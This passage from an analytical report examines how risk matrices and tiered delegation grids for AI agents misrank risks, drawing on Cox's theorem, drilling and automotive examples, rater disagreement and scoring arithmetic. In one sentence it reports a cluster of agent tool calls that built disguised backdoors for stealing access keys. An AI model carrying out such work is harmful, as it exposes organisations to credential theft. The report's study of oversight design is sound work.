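| 1.5% | $6,000 | $90 | Medium | Review | −$28 |
| 0.5% | $7,000 | $35 | Medium | Review | −$72 |

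With actions spread evenly along the line, the grid costs the company an average of about $31 more per action than the best possible treatment. Reviewing everything would cost about $28 more than the best treatment, and reviewing nothing about $3 more, so either policy would cost less than the grid. Nearly all of the grid's extra cost comes from unnecessary reviews.

This result depends on more than a negative correlation between likelihood and severity. If the two always add up to 1.2 instead of 0.75, the correlation is just as strong, but the same grid makes no errors between categories because the largest risks, in the middle of the line, are now rated High. The colouring matters too. On any line where the sum is constant, the expected loss grows as the smaller of the two numbers grows. The colouring that Cox's theorem allows depends only on the lower rating, so it never puts a smaller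 risk above a larger one on such a line. A veto rule applied to likelihood and severity would wrongly order every pair of risks on the line that have different ratings.

Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, accepts that the findings of critics like Cox are mostly valid within the scope of their studies, but objects that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs doesn't show what happens in practice. The blood-infection data that Vatanpour and colleagues collected partly support his objection. Across the twelve infections, frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Even so, the matrix separated low from medium risks correctly. For example, it rated the Epstein-Barr virus medium and the TT virus low, and their calculated risks were 90 and 3.

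They found reversals only after generating four hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, though their calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5 were below that of the TT virus. They concluded that the problem is real but had limited practical scope in their data.

### Do agents make fewer errors where the stakes are higher?

Vatanpour and colleagues expect severity and likelihood to be negatively correlated in many, if not most, settings where people use matrices, since risk management has made serious harms rarer. The same could be true of AI agents. A company is likely to test a payment agent more thoroughly than one that drafts meeting notes, and to give it spending limits and narrower instructions. Companies also choose which actions to delegate, and if they keep agents away from work where errors are both likely and severe, the remaining actions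 will show a negative correlation even if stakes have no effect on error rates.

For AI agents, likelihood and severity may instead rise together. High-stakes tasks are often complex or unusual, which makes errors more likely. Access to external systems can raise both the damage an agent can do and its exposure to hostile content. If so, most cases lie near the diagonal from the green corner to the red one, where a matrix orders risks best.

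Settling the question would require error rates and losses for the same set of agent actions. Neither Cox's analysis nor the blood-infection study covers agents, and ARC doesn't call for these figures. An organisation with its own incident records could check how the two are related by plotting the error rate against the average loss for each kind of action.

### Testing a published delegation table

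Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a grid for teams that share work with AI, and it is detailed enough to test against Cox's conditions. Teams rate each task on how well-defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be and how good the AI's record is on that type of task. The record runs from Unproven through Emerging and Established to Mature. The table then gives a default tier:

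| Task definition, ease of checking, AI's record | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
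| Low definition or low ease of checking | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

In Tier 1 a person does the work with AI support. In Tier 2 the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. In Tier 3 people check only a sample afterwards, starting at 20%. In Tier 4 the AI works independently within set limits, with periodic audits. Only people may do AI-restricted tasks.

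Applying Cox's conditions requires assuming that consequence stands for severity and that the rows run from the least to the greatest likelihood of harm. Likelihood here has to mean the chance that an error occurs and nobody catches it, because ease of checking affects whether people notice an error, not whether the AI makes it. Tier 4 corresponds to green and AI-restricted to red.

On these assumptions, the table satisfies weak consistency. Every AI-restricted task is more likely to go wrong than any Tier 4 task and more harmful if it does, so its expected loss is larger. The table also satisfies betweenness, because other tiers separate the Tier 4 cell from the AI-restricted ones.

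If the lowest bands reach down to zero, Cox's theorem would require the whole Mature row and the whole Low-consequence column to be Tier 4, but in the table only the corner cell is. Following the theorem would mean letting an AI with a Mature record work independently on tasks whose errors could cause legal, financial or safety damage, whereas Bara has a person review all of that work. The requirement also disappears if the lowest bands stop above zero. For example, if even a Mature AI errs at least once in 1,000 tasks and a high-consequence error costs at least $100,000, the expected loss is at least $100 per task, compared with $10 for a Tier 4 task with an error rate of 1% and a loss of $1,000 per error.

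The Unproven row fits the assumptions least well because it describes a lack of evidence rather than a high error rate. A new AI whose true error rate is one in 20,000 tasks would have an expected loss of $5 on a $100,000 task. That is less than the expected loss on the Tier 4 task, but the table would still bar it. The bar is reasonable because nobody could know the error rate in advance, but ratings based on evidence won't always rank risks in their true order.

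Reversals also occur in the middle tiers. Suppose an AI with a Mature record writes price quotes for customers, a well-defined and easily checked task of Medium consequence. It gets 1% of them wrong and each error costs $5,000, so the expected loss is $50 per quote. Another AI, with an Emerging record, summarises internal meetings, a moderately defined and moderately checkable task of Low consequence. It gets 10% wrong and each error costs $100, so the expected loss is $10 per summary. The table puts the quotes in Tier 3, where most go out unread, and the summaries in Tier 2, where a person reviews every one. If a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, it prevents $40 of expected loss on a quote and $8 on a summary, so the company should review the quotes and not the summaries.

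The table may also create the negative correlation between likelihood and severity that Cox warned about, because it keeps AI with an Emerging or Unproven record away from high-consequence tasks. The effect is milder than in the two-by-two example, because the grid gives different risks the same rating instead of rating smaller ones above larger ones. A Mature AI on a high-consequence task, an Established one on a medium-consequence task and an Emerging one on a low-consequence task can all be in Tier 2.

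The table leaves out 7 of the 36 possible combinations of its other three ratings, including a well-defined, easily checked task on which the AI's record is Emerging. In Bara's own scenario, the team assigns Tier 1 to a script that moves production data, even though the consequence is High, the AI's record is Emerging, and the table's only row for an Emerging record makes high-consequence tasks AI-restricted. Bara presents the framework as a design and leaves field studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how often teams using it would run into reversals.

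### How much a reversal costs

Defenders of matrices can reply that a reversal near a cell border does little harm, because the two risks are nearly the same size. This is true when the risks are close on both axes. Suppose two cells both cover likelihoods from 1% to 10% and meet at a loss of $100,000. A 5% chance of losing $99,000 is an expected loss of $4,950, and a 4.9% chance of losing $101,000 is an expected loss of $4,949. The matrix rates the second risk higher, but a manager who fixes it first loses only a dollar in expectation.

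However, two risks can lie close to the same border and still differ greatly in size. A 10% chance of losing $99,000 has an expected loss of $9,900, and a 1% chance of losing $101,000 has one of $1,010. The second risk again gets the higher rating, although its expected loss is almost ten times smaller. The width of the likelihood band limits how large the reversal can be, so a band spanning a factor of 100 would allow a reversal of nearly a hundredfold.

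In an agent grid, even a reversal between nearly equal risks can be expensive, because the two actions get different treatment. Suppose actions in the cell below the border need no review and actions in the cell above it do. If a review costs $1,000 and catches half of all errors, it breaks even at an expected loss of $2,000. Both actions are worth reviewing, since a review would prevent about $2,475 of expected loss on each. The action below the border goes unreviewed, which costs the company an expected net loss of about $1,475.

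In the tenfold reversal, the break-even point lies between the two risks, so following the grid leads to the wrong decision on both. It wastes $495 on reviewing the smaller risk and loses $3,950 by not reviewing the larger one.

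## Where the category boundaries fall and who places a case

In the worked examples so far, the category boundaries were given and everyone was assumed to place a case in the same category. In practice, someone has to choose the boundaries, and whoever places a case often has an interest in the result.

### Moving the boundaries of a drilling matrix

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), tested how much the choice of boundaries matters. They took a published six-by-six matrix for a well that loses drilling fluid, and gave its three possible outcomes these values:

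| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million |

Each outcome gets a score from 1 to 6 on each axis, and the company deals first with the outcome whose two scores have the highest product. With the original boundaries, severe losses come first with 20 points, the well-control problem second with 15 and the blowout last with 12, although the blowout has the largest expected loss.

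The three then replaced the original boundaries with a regular series. The lowest probability category always ended at 1%, and each later boundary was *n* times the one before it. With *n* = 2 the boundaries fall at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and with *n* = 3 at 1%, 3%, 9%, 27% and 81%. They treated the loss axis in the same way, starting from $100,000, and stretched one axis at a time while the other kept its original boundaries. On the probability axis, tiny changes in *n* reordered the outcomes:

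| *n* | Two of the boundaries | Severe losses | Well control | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 4.6% and 9.9% | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 2.20 | 4.8% and 10.6% | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 5.1% and 11.4% | 24 | 20 | 18 |

Although nothing about the well changes, the well-control problem drops from first place to last when a category boundary moves past the problem's 10% probability, and the blowout drops from joint first to last when another boundary moves past 5%.

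They repeated the test with 1 as the worst score, a convention used in 5 of the 30 industry papers they reviewed. The ranking changed with *n* in three of the four set-ups. In the fourth, with higher scores meaning worse outcomes and a stretched loss axis, the ranking was always severe losses, well control, blowout, the exact reverse of the ranking by expected loss.

This example covers one well with three outcomes, and two of them have round probabilities, near which a category boundary was likely to fall. Severe losses and the well-control problem also have nearly the same expected loss, so swapping their ranks matters little. Changes in the blowout's rank matter more because its expected loss is about twice that of either of the others.

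According to JPT, there is no scientific method for designing the ranges, so many practitioners use whatever their company's best-practice document contains. An agent grid is a partial exception, because an organisation can put the line between "no approval" and "approval" at the break-even point for a review. But that point is a level of expected loss, so if the organisation rates likelihood and severity separately, it still has to decide where to divide each axis.

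### Definitions that overlap or leave gaps

Boundaries also differ between documents that use the same words. Among the papers Thomas and colleagues reviewed, one defines Frequent as more than once a year and another as more than once in ten years. An event that happens every five years is therefore Probable under the first definition and Frequent under the second.

Category boundaries can be unclear within a single document too. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in cars, engineers rate each hazardous situation for severity, for how well the driver could control it, and for exposure, meaning how often drivers meet it. Together the ratings give either no special safety level or a level from A to D, with much stricter requirements at each step. Krisper examines two neighbouring exposure classes in the standard's informative examples. Class E2 covers situations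 that occur "a few times a year for the great majority of drivers", and class E3 covers those that occur "once a month or more often for an average driver".

A situation that drivers meet eight times a year falls between E2 and E3. Other situations fit both, because the two classes refer to different groups of drivers. Suppose 80% of drivers tow a trailer three times a year and the other 20% do it every week. If 80% counts as a great majority, towing belongs in E2. But the average over all drivers is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 52, or 12.8 times a year, which is more than once a month and belongs in E3. For the most severe and least controllable hazards, choosing E2 gives level B and choosing E3 gives level C.

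Krisper adds that engineers may measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by its share of operating time, and that switching between them can change the score entirely. According to Krisper, moving a borderline case down one level, from D to C, halves the development effort.

### Errors per action and errors per day

For an AI agent, the choice of unit can move a case from one end of the likelihood scale to the other. Suppose an agent makes one error in 10,000 actions, takes 5,000 actions a day and makes its errors independently of one another. The chance of a day without any error is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one error is 39%. On the original probability scale of the drilling matrix, the same agent gets four different ratings:

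| Unit | Actions | Chance of at least one error | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.01% | Rare (lowest of six) |
| One hour of an eight-hour day | 625 | 6% | Unlikely (third) |
| One day | 5,000 | 39% | Occasional (fifth) |
| Five-day week | 25,000 | 92% | Likely (highest) |

All four ratings are correct. Counting over a longer period doesn't change whether reviewing each action is worthwhile, because the cost and benefit of review grow in proportion. It can change the likelihood category, because the boundaries stay at 1%, 5% and 10% while the probability changes with the unit.

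The unit for likelihood should therefore match the decision. Deciding whether a person should approve each action requires the likelihood per action. Deciding whether to run the agent at all, or how many people to keep available to repair its mistakes, requires the likelihood over days or weeks. If a grid describes likelihood only with words like "rare" and "likely", each assessor has to choose the unit, and one who wants a low rating can get it honestly by counting per action.

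The 39% also depends on the errors being independent. If a misread instruction caused errors in batches of 50, the same average error rate would mean a batch on about one day in 100. The daily likelihood rating would fall by several categories, but the damage on a bad day would be far greater.

### How people choose a category

Even with the unit settled, people read the category names differently. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. One group saw only the words, another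 could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two other groups saw a numerical range next to each term.

In the groups that saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Having the table available helped only a little. Printing the range beside the word helped more, cutting the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

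These volunteers interpreted words that someone else had chosen, but the same disagreement would affect an assessor choosing a word. If one colleague calls any probability below a third "unlikely" and another only those below a tenth, they will give different ratings to an agent that fails 20% of the time.

Assessors also seem to avoid the ends of a scale. Eight to Late reports an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of scoring methods, in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. Most cases then differ by a single step, so moving one of them by a step can change its classification. Thomas and colleagues checked six oil-industry papers with more than 15 rated outcomes each and found that 83% of probability scores and 52% of consequence scores lay in the middle of the scale. If scores were spread evenly over five levels, 60% would lie in the middle three, so only the probability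 scores suggest avoidance. Those scores might also be high in the middle because people seldom record events that are nearly impossible.

In an agent grid with three tiers, the middle tier is usually the one where a person approves each action. Assessors who avoid extremes would send too many harmless actions there, wasting reviewers' time, along with some actions that the agent shouldn't attempt at all.

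But experts sometimes disagree by more than one step. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots responded to simulated users who might be at risk of suicide. They disagreed on 229 ratings, and the most common disagreement (27.5%) was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue that teams building AI systems have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, because a higher rating may delay the launch or require spending on controls. They also expect a first estimate to anchor later ones. They draw on research into bias and industrial accidents, and don't measure how often AI teams underrate risks. The size of the incentive is easier to estimate. For example, if an agent pays 1,000 invoices a week and each review costs $5, a rating just below the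 approval threshold saves $5,000 a week. If teams often underrate risks to avoid review, an organisation should find many ratings just below the threshold and few just above it.

### Access requests and permission changes at Dayos

The most detailed published example of someone drawing these lines for an agent comes from Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's framework. Before letting its agent handle internal IT requests, the company scored every type of ticket on three questions. How bad is it if the agent gets this wrong? Can the action be undone? Is it realistic for a human to review it at each step? The scores produced three tiers:

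| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Acts once the user confirms; no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate, partially reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to integrations between systems | Diagnoses and proposes a fix; an engineer signs off |
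| 3 | 10% | High, limited reversibility | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

The hardest boundary to apply seems to be the one between "access requests" in Tier 1 and "permission modifications" in Tier 3. An employee who asks to read a folder of salary data is making an access request, but the administrator has to modify a permission to grant it. The wording of the ticket could decide whether the agent acts alone or may not act at all, and the case would skip Tier 2, in which an engineer checks. Cox's betweenness condition was meant to prevent such jumps.

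Dayos may well have a rule for telling access requests from permission modifications. A natural one would be that an access request gives someone a role that company policy already entitles them to, while a permission modification changes what a role allows. IMDA's account doesn't include one, so another company that copied the table would have to write its own.

The safeguards in Tier 1 are also weaker for access requests than for its other tickets. The agent proposes an action and the user confirms it or objects. This works for a password reset because the user can tell whether the new password works, but an employee who is given too much access has little reason to object.

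A designated reviewer audits a cross-section of Tier 1 actions every two weeks. Dayos reasons that errors can be corrected without lasting damage because every Tier 1 action is reversible. However, an administrator can revoke an employee's access in seconds but can't undo the disclosure of anything the employee read or copied in the meantime. An assessor could therefore defend rating the access grant as fully reversible or not.

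The middle of the scale is also hard to apply because an action can become harder to reverse over time. A wrong entry in the chart of accounts is easy to correct on the day and much harder to correct after the company has published figures based on it. IMDA similarly warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, such as a contract. "Fully", "partially" and "limited" would be easier to apply if each specified the time and effort needed to undo the action, for instance "one person can restore the earlier state within an hour, and nobody outside the company has seen the result".

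The question about human review fits least well into a ranking by risk. If review is unrealistic for a severe action that occurs thousands of times a day, that could be a reason to automate the action or to bar the agent from taking it. The tier labels mention only severity and reversibility, so the effect of the human review score isn't visible. IMDA reports that the agent saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so there is no evidence of how well the boundaries have worked.

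### Language models as raters

An agent may take too many kinds of action for people to rate them all, so some organisations have a language model do it. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that an action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

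The example group with the highest average risk, 6.0, consisted of backdoors for stealing access keys, disguised as ordinary software features. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, although Dayos bars its agent from all production deployments. Based on these averages, a grid that required approval for scores of 7 or higher would let all four groups through without approval.

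The low scores may be partly accurate, since Anthropic believes that many of the data thefts were tests, and an average can hide severe individual cases. Anthropic also wanted to survey how people use agents, not to set permissions. Still, the study shows that a score from 1 to 10 determines little until someone decides what each level permits. Privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data, so they could check Claude's ratings only against internal data where possible.

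The share of cases that count as irreversible also depends on whether the unit is a call or a whole task. Anthropic couldn't link calls into whole tasks, so it reported that 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible. If those calls were spread at random, about a third of 50-call tasks would contain at least one.

Other studies have measured how well model raters agree, mostly using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), several language models judged risks in AI answers to patients. Their alpha was between 0.53 and 0.71 for the four categories recognisable from wording, such as how an answer expresses a dose. It was 0.31 for overconfident assertions and 0.19 for high-alert medication, both of which require clinical judgement, and 0.48 for overall risk. On overconfidence,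 the judges disagreed as much about whether the problem was present as about how serious it was.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) comes closer to agent tiers, because its raters judged whether an agent's action was safe. Three people labelled each item, with an alpha of 0.76 on this question. A panel of five language models matched the human label in 66 of 84 cases, or 79%. Across all the questions in the study, agreement rose to 97.7% when the five models were unanimous. The study deliberately included cases that had split the panel, so agreement on everyday actions may be higher than these overall figures. A company could let a unanimous panel place an action and pass split decisions to a person.

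### Better definitions and second raters

Measurable definitions can reduce disagreement. Murphy and Matthews propose replacing the usual judgements of likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors. To assess the chance of a bias incident, for example, a team would record whether anyone has tested the system for bias and how often such incidents have happened before. Budescu recommends printing a numerical range beside every verbal term and setting the cut-offs to match how people already use the terms. In a reanalysis of survey answers from Australia and Britain, cut-offs derived from Americans' everyday use of the words raised the share of consistent readings from 26% to about 40%.

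Even so, most readings were inconsistent, and countable criteria don't always help. When *Read and Ignore* (2026) replaced a five-point rating of how substantial a text was with a count of ten checkable particulars, agreement fell from 0.35 to 0.22 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha. The task didn't involve risk, but the result shows that raters can disagree about what to count.

The choice of boundary is still arbitrary when categories have measurable definitions. In the drilling test, every probability was known and every category had exact limits, but the ranking still changed with *n*. Exact limits may even help a team see how far an estimate has to move to pass.

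Worked examples are most useful in pairs, with one on each side of a category boundary. IMDA's pair for reversibility, a meeting booking and an email to an outsider, settles the easy cases. Dayos would need a pair such as "adds a new salesperson to the standard sales group" in Tier 1 and "gives the sales group access to salary data" in Tier 3. A scale for language models also needs examples, particularly for the middle scores, where Anthropic's short description gives none.

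Two raters who work separately can catch mistakes that one would miss. If each rates a dangerous type of action too low 10% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the higher rating wins, the action ends up rated too low only 1% of the time. This also produces more false alarms, because if each rates a harmless type too high 10% of the time, 19% of harmless types end up rated too high. The raters' mistakes won't be fully independent if they share a vague definition or a deadline, or if both are copies of the same language model. It would help if the second rater came from outside the project and didn't see the first rating, which could anchor the second. A second rating adds only modest work where a company rates types of action, as Dayos does, because a single rating may cover thousands of tickets.

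### What rounding up costs

Some cases will remain doubtful, and a common precaution is to put them in the higher tier. This is often worthwhile even when the doubt is small. Suppose the expected loss on a type of ticket is probably $1 but might be $50, a review costs $5, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. Reviewing these tickets is worthwhile once the chance that the true figure is $50 exceeds about 11%.

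The calculation changes if the reviewers have no time to spare. Suppose engineers review 300 of every 1,000 tickets, as at Dayos, and each of the 300 has an expected loss of $20. Catching 80% of errors prevents $4,800 of expected loss. If the company rounds up 200 doubtful Tier 1 tickets with an expected loss of $10 each, and the engineers still catch 80%, they prevent $6,400. The additional $1,600 more than covers the $1,000 cost of the extra reviews. But the engineers now have 500 tickets to check, and if haste lowers their catch rate to 50%, they prevent only $4,000. Rounding up prevents less loss than before whenever the catch rate drops below 60%.

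Moving a case from Tier 2 to Tier 3 takes more human work, because a person must then do the whole job instead of checking a proposal. Rounding up twice can also exaggerate the risk. If an assessor raises both a doubtful likelihood and a doubtful severity by one category, and each category covers a factor of ten, the case moves to a cell whose expected losses are a hundred times larger. It is safer to rate both as accurately as possible and round up only once, when choosing the tier.

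## Adding, multiplying and averaging category scores

Once each factor has a category, a grid must combine the categories into one tier. Many agent grids do this by numbering the categories, for example 1 for Low, 2 for Medium and 3 for High, and calculating with the numbers. The resulting tier can depend on which numbers the designer happened to pick.

### Four types of scale

The usual objection to this arithmetic comes from psychology. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes four types of scale by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information.

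- **Nominal:** the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. Any two can swap places.
- **Ordinal:** the numbers give an order, as in the hardness scale for minerals. Any renumbering that keeps the order is acceptable.
- **Interval:** the steps are equal but the zero is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. One can multiply every value by a constant and add another constant.
- **Ratio:** the scale has a true zero, as with length and weight. One can only multiply every value by a constant, for example to turn kilograms into pounds.

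A calculation makes sense on a scale if its result stays true under every permissible change of scale. Twenty kilograms is twice ten kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

Risk categories are usually ordinal, so the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 carry no more information than 1, 5, 50 and 1,000. If the numbers are multiplied, the results depend on which set was chosen. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority multiplies ranks in its example matrix. According to Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), the scores imply that a Remote and Hazardous event is exactly twice as risky as an Improbable and Major one. The first event is one step higher on each axis, so if every step stood for a tenfold increase, it would be 100 times as risky.

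Stevens thought that, strictly, nobody should average ranks, but that doing so often gives useful results, with an error that grows as the steps between ranks become more unequal. Later statisticians criticised his classification of measurement scales itself, among them Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. So anyone who objects that a grid multiplies ranks also has to check whether a different but equally reasonable numbering would change the tiers.

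### Counting up and counting down

The simplest renumbering is to reverse the scale so that 1 is the worst rank. Five of the 30 oil-industry papers in the survey that JPT summarises did this. The drilling example shows how reversing the scale affects the product of two ranks. Each pair below gives the probability rank first and the loss rank second.

| Outcome | Ranks if 6 is worst | Product | Ranks if 1 is worst | Product |
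|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 5 and 4 | 20 | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| Well-control problem | 3 and 5 | 15 | 4 and 2 | 8 |
| Blowout | 2 and 6 | 12 | 5 and 1 | 5 |

If 6 is worst, the blowout comes last, as before. If 1 is worst, the company starts with the lowest product, and the blowout comes first, even though the categories are the same. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Reidar Bratvold, who co-wrote the survey, asked whether such a technique would withstand scrutiny in court. Julian Talbot, who defends risk matrices, also thinks multiplying likelihood by consequence sets them up to fail.

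Adding the ranks avoids this problem. The sums are 9, 8 and 8 in one direction and 5, 6 and 6 in the other, so severe losses come first either way. Reversing the scale subtracts each sum from 14, which keeps the risks in the same order. The order can still change if the steps between ranks become unequal.

### Four ratings multiplied in CBRA

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies ratings for a system's criticality, autonomy, access permissions and impact radius (the most harm it could plausibly do in one incident). The Alliance describes the levels in words. For example, permissions are low if the system has narrow, read-only access to non-sensitive data, medium if it can make targeted changes or read sensitive data in a well-separated area, and high if it can change live systems, alter policies or handle encryption keys.

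The numbers attached to these levels are inconsistent. The white paper says it rates each factor on a five-point scale, but the scale it prints is Low = 1, Medium = 2 and High = 3. A tool that suggests marketing content is rated 1 on all four factors and scores 1. An agent that can change the access policies of a company's live systems is rated 3, 2, 3 and 3 and scores 48, but those ratings multiply to 54. No four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. Because 48 is divisible by 3 but not by 9, exactly one rating would have to be 3, and the other three would have to multiply to 16. With each of them at most 2, they can multiply to no more than 8.

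A rating scale from 1 to 4 would allow a score of 48, for example by multiplying 4, 3, 2 and 2. Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a third-party guide, uses this scale and classes scores of 1 to 6 as Low, 7 to 24 as Medium and 25 or more as High. The Alliance's web text describes the tiers through examples and has no cut-off scores, so two companies could apply CBRA to the same agent and calculate different scores.

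Suppose the third-party version is right, and compare two agents under two numberings:

| Ratings | Score with steps 1, 2, 3, 4 | Tier | Score with steps 1, 5, 50, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Low | 1,000 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 8 | Medium | 125 |

Replacing the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 5, 50 and 1,000 keeps the categories in the same order, but it makes the first agent's score eight times the second's instead of half. Both sets of values are invented. With the original values, an agent with two ratings of 4 and two of 1 scores 4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 16, which is only Medium.

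The Alliance's two examples can't show this problem, because the policy-changing agent is rated higher than the marketing tool on all four factors and any numbering would therefore put it first. With four factors and four levels, one profile is at least as high as the other on every factor in only about 30% of pairs of different profiles. If each factor can have its own numbering, the order of every other pair depends on the numbers chosen. The 30% figure will be higher among real agents if their ratings tend to rise and fall together.

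Cloud Security Alliance staff also argue that, because the score is multiplicative, small improvements to an agent's guardrails or permissions can greatly reduce total risk. But the size of the drop in the score depends on how the levels are numbered. Lowering autonomy from 2 to 1 always halves the score, whether the new approval step prevents most of the harm or hardly any. Permissions also count twice, because the impact rating already reflects the permissions and autonomy the company granted. If the policy-changing agent loses some permissions and its impact rating falls as a result, its score drops from 54 to 24.

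The white paper does advise companies to keep the four ratings on file, because two vendors with the same total can have very different risks. A company that looks at the ratings and ignores their product avoids the arithmetic problem but needs another way to choose the tier.

### Averages and the veto rule in ARC

Besides the veto rule, Liu and colleagues' ARC scheme uses an average to separate the two lower tiers. An agent is Low risk if all twelve ratings are 1 and their average is below 1.5. It is Medium risk if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5.

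The highest rating alone determines the tier. The requirement that the average be below 1.5 has no effect, because any rating above 1 already rules out Low, and if all twelve ratings are 1, the average is exactly 1.

That is fortunate, because the average would sort agents badly. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages 1.17, and so does ARC's example of a knowledge assistant, which has two 2s and ten 1s. Suppose an agent scores two 3s, because it has full authority to execute transactions and can't reverse them, and 1s for everything else. Its average is 1.33, which would make it Low risk if the Low tier covered all averages under 1.5, but the veto rule makes it High risk.

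Taking the highest rating is also valid on an ordinal scale. Renumbering ARC's levels as 1, 10 and 500 wouldn't move any agent to another tier, as long as the rule still referred to the top level. But the rule requires a judgement that the top level of each dimension deserves the same treatment, so that long-term memory, for example, counts as much as irreversible actions.

A veto rule also makes the tier depend heavily on a single rating. ARC gives full authority to execute transactions a 3, and Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that carry out financial or commercial actions. Yet their example of a transaction agent is rated 1 on this dimension, the rating for read-only or advisory systems, and is in the Medium tier. Changing that rating to 3 would raise the agent's average only from 1.25 to 1.42 but would make it High risk.

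### Impact, autonomy and tools in one score

*Recursive Governance*, written for banks, combines multiplication, addition and a cap. Its impact score runs from 1 for an agent that only retrieves information, through 5 for one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker, to 10 for one that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Its autonomy score runs from 1, where a person approves every action, through 2, where actions go ahead after a waiting period unless someone intervenes, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.

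A third score covers the agent's tools. A read-only tool counts 0.5 for internal data or 1 for external data, a tool that makes reversible changes counts 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes counts 5. The total can't exceed 20. The risk score is then

*R* = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, the most dangerous. Those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Before deployment, Tier 1 agents must pass tests with hostile inputs and provide at least 500 samples of their reasoning, while Tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. The first three agents below come from the paper's simulated inventory of 17, and the fourth is a new example.

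| Agent | Impact | Autonomy | Tool score | *R* | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade execution | 10 | 5 | 13 | 35.2 | 1 |
| Document classification | 7 | 3 | 9 | 16.2 | 2 |
| Log indexing, 60 read-only tools | 2 | 1 | 20 (capped) | 9.2 | 3 |
| Trading with a waiting period, one irreversible tool | 10 | 2 | 5 | 14.0 | 3 |

The cap works well for the log indexer, which would have scored 32 if the formula had added an uncapped term for its 60 tools to the product of impact and autonomy. The fourth agent shows a weakness in the formula. It can place irreversible trades unless someone stops it in time, yet it needs fewer tests than an agent that classifies documents. Its low autonomy score offsets its high impact score, which makes sense only if someone is reliably watching during the waiting period.

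*Recursive Governance* claims that a large number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. Its proof shows only that the tool score, which contributes at most 8 points, can't reach Tier 2 by itself. An agent with an impact of 8, an autonomy of 3 and no tools scores 14.4 and is in Tier 3. Giving it five read-only internal tools adds 1 point and moves it to Tier 2. Without their tool scores, five of the six Tier 2 agents in the simulated inventory would drop to Tier 3.

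### When adding ranks is sound

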